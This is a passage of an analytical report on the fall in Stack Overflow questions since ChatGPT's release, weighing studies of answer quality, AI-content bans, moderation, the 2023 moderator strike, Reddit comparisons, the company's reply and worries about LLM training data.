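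To look for machine-written answers, the team tested a detector on 500 human answers and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. At a very strict setting, about 70% of the answers it flagged were ChatGPT's, so it flagged machine-written answers only about 2.3 times as often as human ones. On Stack Overflow, it flagged 1% to 2% of answers just before ChatGPT's release, presumably all false alarms, and 3.5% in the days after. At that accuracy, it would have flagged only 2% to 5% even if ChatGPT had written every answer. A rise to 3.5% would therefore mean that ChatGPT was writing more than half of all answers within days, which is not credible. The flagged share dipped when the site's ban began and then recovered, which suggests that some of the flagged answers were machine-written, but the detector cannot measure how common such answers were.

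By 2024 the team favoured another explanation. In their Communications of the ACM column, they wrote that falling participation had led to significantly worse answers, and according to the talk, the change "appears to be driven by a shrinking crowd". According to the slides, the effect disappears entirely once the regression includes a fixed effect for each user, which compares each person's answers only with their own other answers. The decline is therefore a composition effect, meaning that the mix of people answering changed but individuals did not, on average, get worse at it.

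This does not rule out the original explanation. An account that first appeared after ChatGPT's release has no earlier answers to compare with, so a regression with user fixed effects cannot detect whether new accounts posted poor machine-written answers. The shrinking crowd also doesn't fit the pattern across topics well. If losing people made answers worse, answers about Python should have worsened more than answers about Azure, but the opposite happened. Poor ChatGPT answers from new accounts would explain both results, though the evidence for them is indirect.

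Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no decline in answer quality. The shares of good, bad and neutral answers continued on their previous trends. Burtch's team left out answers without votes, but this cannot explain the difference, because if the shares of good and bad answers are stable among all answers, the share of bad answers among those with votes is stable too.

The findings might differ because the studies relied on different questions. The working paper compared answers to the same question from before and after the release, so its estimate depends on questions that kept receiving answers over a long period. Most questions probably get their answers within days. Late answers to old questions could have become worse while answers to new questions, which dominate del Rio-Chanona's shares, stayed the same. Burtch's finding would then apply to a small part of the site.

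Shan and Qiu's study of Stack Overflow users was more favourable. Qiu told the University of Florida that AI helped users write more answers and made them more organised and readable, but that relying on it too heavily could reduce participation because people had to check and refine its output. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* cites work by Kabir and colleagues, who found incorrect, redundant or irrelevant information in more than half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions. Answers could therefore become easier to read and still attract more downvotes if they were wrong.

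### Effects of banning AI answers

Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content could also have changed the quality of answers. Using a form of synthetic control, Wang and Zheng (2024) found in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that a ban can make answers fewer and worse, which discourages people from asking questions, especially good ones. If the same happened on Stack Overflow, some of the decline in answers that Burtch's team found would come from the ban rather than from ChatGPT itself.

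Ma and colleagues found the opposite in smaller Stack Exchange communities, where the number of questions rose after a ban, though only outside science and technology. A ban may reassure people who want a human reply about cooking or language more than it does programmers who want working code. The evidence on bans is too mixed to tell what would have happened to Stack Overflow's answers without a ban.

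### Which findings conflict

The findings about new users differ mostly because the studies define "new" differently. Researchers could settle the disagreement with the public data by sorting posts by both account age and number of earlier posts, and by counting questions separately from answers. The findings that questions got harder and that votes stayed flat are also compatible, because difficulty and usefulness differ. The remaining conflicts concern quality. The journal version of Xue's study reports that questions got substantially better, while del Rio-Chanona's team found almost no change. Burtch's team reports that answers got worse, while del Rio-Chanona's team found that answer quality was stable.

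## The fall to under 1,000 questions a month, and the dispute over its causes

### The monthly counts

Stack Overflow users posted 969 new questions in September 2026, less than 1% of the number they posted in the month of ChatGPT's release. KIberblick took these counts from the Data Explorer in late October 2026:

| Month | New questions | Fall since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 109,120 | |
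| December 2024 | 17,915 | 84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 96% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 98% |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | 99% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 99% |

By 24 October users had posted another 808, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month.

The number of questions fell by a larger percentage each year. Fernandez (2026), in *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026*, gives 1,336,266 questions for 2022, 788,512 for 2023, 398,648 for 2024 and 108,981 for 2025, so the yearly falls were 41%, 49% and 73%. The slower decline that del Rio-Chanona's team saw between May 2023 and May 2024 did not last. Users asked slightly fewer questions in all of 2025 than in November 2022 alone.

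Published counts for the same month often differ because the usual query includes only questions that still exist, and people keep deleting them. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) was followed a week later by Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), which gave 1,304. By late October the count was 1,175. July lost 19% of its questions in about eleven weeks. March 2014 lost only 35 of its 207,204 over the same period, because most deletions from that month happened long ago.

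Counts for recent months are therefore higher than they will be later. When KIberblick ran the query, August had ended almost eight weeks earlier and September less than four, so the real gap between them is probably wider than 50 questions. August's count may well have dropped below 1,000 since. Charts can also differ because, as wiert.me points out, a separate Data Explorer query includes deleted questions.

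Deletions cannot explain every mismatch, because they can only lower a total. Fernandez, writing in August, reported 1,076 questions for June 2026, but KIberblick's later count is 1,705. The smaller number may come from a query run before June was over, since it equals about 19 days of questions at that month's average rate.

### How much of the loss came before ChatGPT

The monthly question count fell by 206,200 between its peak in March 2014 and September 2026. About 98,000 of that drop, just under 48%, happened over the more than eight and a half years before ChatGPT's release. The other 108,000 happened in the less than four years after it, a 99% fall from the monthly count at the time of the release.

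The first figure supports blaming the site's culture and the second supports blaming AI, but the rates of decline are more informative. The monthly count of questions fell by about 7% a year before the release and by about 71% a year after it. At the old rate, users would still have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Even if the decline had sped up to 30% a year for reasons unrelated to LLMs, they would have asked about 28,000. Something that changed after 2022 must account for most of the later fall.

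LLMs are the obvious explanation for the fall, but the early studies' methods cannot measure how much of it they caused. Burtch's team compared the winter of 2022–23 with the one before. Repeating that comparison a year later would measure only any additional effect, because programmers had ChatGPT in both winters. Researchers could keep 2021–22 as the baseline, but they would then attribute everything that happened at Stack Overflow over four years to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona's comparison sites were no longer useful as controls by mid-2023, because LLM use had spread to them too. A synthetic control built from popular websites has a similar problem now that search engines put AI summaries above their links.

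The decline also reinforces itself, because contributors have less reason to visit when there are fewer questions to answer, and the remaining askers then wait longer for help. Earlier losses probably explain some of the questions missing in 2026, and whether those count as an effect of LLMs depends on how that effect is defined.

The growth in programmers' use of AI matches the timing of the decline only loosely. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of survey respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The last increase is too small to explain a 73% fall in questions by itself, but people were also using different tools. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents, which can read a project's files and run its code. They can help with questions that depend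 on private code, which ChatGPT handled badly in 2023. The spread of agents may be why the decline sped up, but the only evidence is that the two happened at about the same time.

### Moderation and other explanations

Many programmers think Stack Overflow drove its users away. According to KIberblick, many commenters discussing the latest counts on the technology forum Hacker News blamed quickly closed questions and a harsh tone towards beginners. Huxiu reports that users closed or voted down nearly half of newcomers' questions after moderation became stricter in 2014.

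Programmers could get help elsewhere before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video tutorials and, from around 2020, Discord and Telegram groups where asking was more relaxed. Questions on Stack Overflow began falling faster at about the same time, in June 2020. Some of the fall may also reflect the site's success, because programmers who find an existing answer don't need to ask.

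These explanations account for the slow decline up to 2022, but they explain much less of the fall since then, because the site had already been strict for most of a decade and there is no sign that it suddenly became much stricter. Many users interviewed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) wanted more moderation to curb the misuse of AI, and one said that moderators who calmed arguments were a reason to stay. People who had already left because of moderators might have answered differently.

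Moderation could still have made the effect of ChatGPT larger. Suppose a site would lose 20 of its 100 questions to strict moderation alone and 50 to a chatbot alone, but loses 90 to the two together because users who resent the moderators are the quickest to switch. Removing the chatbot would bring back 70 questions and relaxing the moderation would bring back 40, which adds up to 110, more than the 90 lost. If the causes interacted like this at Stack Overflow, there is no single correct way to divide the decline between them.

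### The 2023 strike

The best-documented conflict between the company and its volunteers is the June 2023 strike. For *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), Wu, Ajmani and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages from Stack Exchange's policy forum and interviewed 14 users, moderators and former employees.

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people they suspected of posting AI-generated answers. The next day it published a policy that conflicted with that instruction. Moderators organised on a private Discord channel and announced a strike on 5 June. The company had also paused its bulk release of the site's posts, which angered contributors who had written on the understanding that their posts would stay free for anyone to reuse.

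The interviewees traced their distrust to earlier events, especially those of 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning and several others resigned in protest. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI would not have caused a strike in 2015. The "fire" in the study's title is therefore the strike, not the loss of questions. Wu and colleagues rely on Burtch's estimate for the fall in activity.

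The strike cannot explain the early estimates, because it began after both teams' data ended. It is unclear whether it raised or lowered later post counts overall, because strikers stopped asking and answering questions but also stopped removing spam. An agreement ended the strike in August 2023, and the steepest yearly fall in questions came two years later.

A lasting effect through answerers is more plausible. Some interviewees contributed less to the site during and after the strike and put more into their own blogs or into Codidact, a non-profit alternative. Codidact has stayed small, however, and one interviewee who had moved there said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

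Most people who asked questions probably paid little attention to these disputes. The interviewees had spent between 5 and 14 years on Stack Exchange, yet one of them, who read the site without posting, first learned about Monica from discussions of the strike. The study is good evidence of why committed volunteers lost faith in the company, but occasional users, such as a student with one question about Python, had different reasons to leave.

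### Reddit's programming forums

Burtch and colleagues found no detectable decline in daily posts to Reddit forums that matched Stack Overflow's popular tags, either overall or in individual forums. Their comparison with the previous year and their second method, matrix completion, gave the same result. If ChatGPT alone determined where programmers asked for help, these forums should have shrunk too.

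The team attributes the contrast to social ties. People go to Stack Overflow for answers, which a chatbot can also give, whereas Reddit's programming forums have more conversation and a stronger sense of community. On this view, a site could protect itself by helping its users socialise.

Missing data weaken the comparison. The team had no posting counts for Reddit's forums on JavaScript, jQuery and Django, and left out other topics that had no clear equivalent on Reddit. JavaScript and Django were among the topics that lost many questions on Stack Overflow, so a decline on Reddit should have been easiest to see in those two forums.

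The two sites also host different kinds of posts. A Reddit post may be a request for help, a news story, a joke or a project someone wants to show off. If requests for help fell by 20 a day while posts about ChatGPT rose by 20, the total would not change. Programmers who left Stack Overflow may also have taken some of their questions to Reddit, which would hide a drop in questions from Reddit's existing users.

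The data stop in mid-March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Even on Stack Overflow the decline took about eight weeks to appear, so a slower decline on Reddit could easily have started after the data stop. Counts from 2024 onwards would be a much stronger test, since by then most programmers were using AI tools.

Even a lasting difference would not prove that social ties caused it, because the team did not measure those ties. Reddit's forums also tend to accept vague questions, matters of opinion and repeats of old topics, all of which Stack Overflow closes, so strict moderation could explain the result equally well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing forums on the same site that are equally strict but differ in how often members talk to people they already know.

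A newer study offers some indirect support for the role of social ties. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes work by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University on seven Stack Exchange communities. In the communities where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active a year after joining fell by nearly half following ChatGPT's release, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. Regulars presumably know more people on the site, but they also have more reputation to lose and may enjoy answering for its own sake, so they could have stayed for several reasons. The result is also hard to reconcile with Ching's finding that experts' departures sped up on Stack Overflow.

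Wu and colleagues cite early evidence of similar losses for some types of Wikipedia article, but don't give their size. Since Wikipedia has different owners and rules, a solid estimate of its losses would help show how much of Stack Overflow's decline is due to its own management.

### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community published a response to reports of the site's death. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) quotes it at length. The vice-president does not dispute the counts, but argues that people now reach the site's knowledge in other ways and that neither the knowledge nor the company is disappearing.

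In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions. According to the response, developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check AI-generated answers. In the company's summary of the survey, the share who come to check AI-generated answers is 16%, down from the year before.

Advanced questions can only have risen as a share of all questions. Even if just 1% of the questions in November 2022 were advanced, that was about 1,090, more than the total for September 2026.

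Like the 2023 survey, this one probably under-represents people who have left the site. The company recruits respondents through messages and banner adverts on the site, its blog, email lists and social media, according to *Stack Overflow Survey*, a page on the OECD's AI website. The share of all programmers who visit less is therefore probably above 64%. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, about a third of the number in 2023, and many questions received only around 14,000 to 21,000 answers.

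The reply is more convincing about the business. AI developers use the archive to train models and to look up answers, and the company sells Stack Internal, a version for organisations' private knowledge. According to Techzine, the owners reported growing revenue despite the fall in questions. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, made the same case earlier in the year in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), calling the company "far from dead". But a company can do well selling access to an archive that has almost stopped growing, at least until the answers go out of date.

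Stack Overflow for Agents, now in beta, might add to the archive by letting AI agents share what they have learned and check one another's solutions. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* reports that agents use it more for short notes and blueprints than for questions and answers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* proposes a similar remedy, in which an AI tool posts a user's question and its own answer to the community under an "AI-generated" label. Some interviewees wanted the tool to do this only with the user's consent. The proposal would bring back the problem that led to the 2022 ban unless someone checks the answers.

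### Whether LLMs will run short of training data

Both early teams warned that LLMs could reduce the supply of data used to train them. Burtch and colleagues wrote that a fall in new posts would add to existing worries about the amount of text available and could reduce the value of the licensing deals that AI companies had signed with sites like Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues predicted that less open data would limit the training of future models. They doubted that machine-written text could fill the gap, and compared training on it to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

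So far there is little sign of such a limit in programming. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks, mostly involving software, that models can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Over the same period, new questions on Stack Overflow almost disappeared.

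The models did not need a steady flow of new questions to improve this quickly. The old questions are still there, and *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's blog post, counts 24.14 million of them. Developers can also train models on public code and documentation, and a model can often test its code by running it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues themselves noted that companies can learn from users' conversations with their models.

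A shortage could still appear in narrower areas. KIberblick notes that programmers now write very few public answers about new frameworks and versions, and calls it an open question whether documentation and code can make up for this. A model might complete a day's work in a familiar language and still give outdated advice about a library that changed last month. METR's overall measure might not reveal that weakness.

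Losing the open record is a separate harm that better models do not repair. Answers on Stack Overflow are dated, and other users can add that one stopped working in version 3. A chatbot's answer stays in one person's history, where nobody else can find or correct it. KIberblick gives the example of a team in which five people ask an AI agent the same question and get five slightly different answers.

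Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also saw a threat to competition. If a leading AI company learns from private conversations while public ones decline, its rivals lose a source of data that everyone could once use. Rapid progress in AI does not remove this advantage, and it gives programmers even less reason to ask in public. Some public discussion continues, for example in the GitHub forums of many software projects, so the fall at Stack Overflow overstates the total loss. But those conversations are scattered across thousands of projects, whereas Stack Overflow kept its discussions in one searchable public archive.
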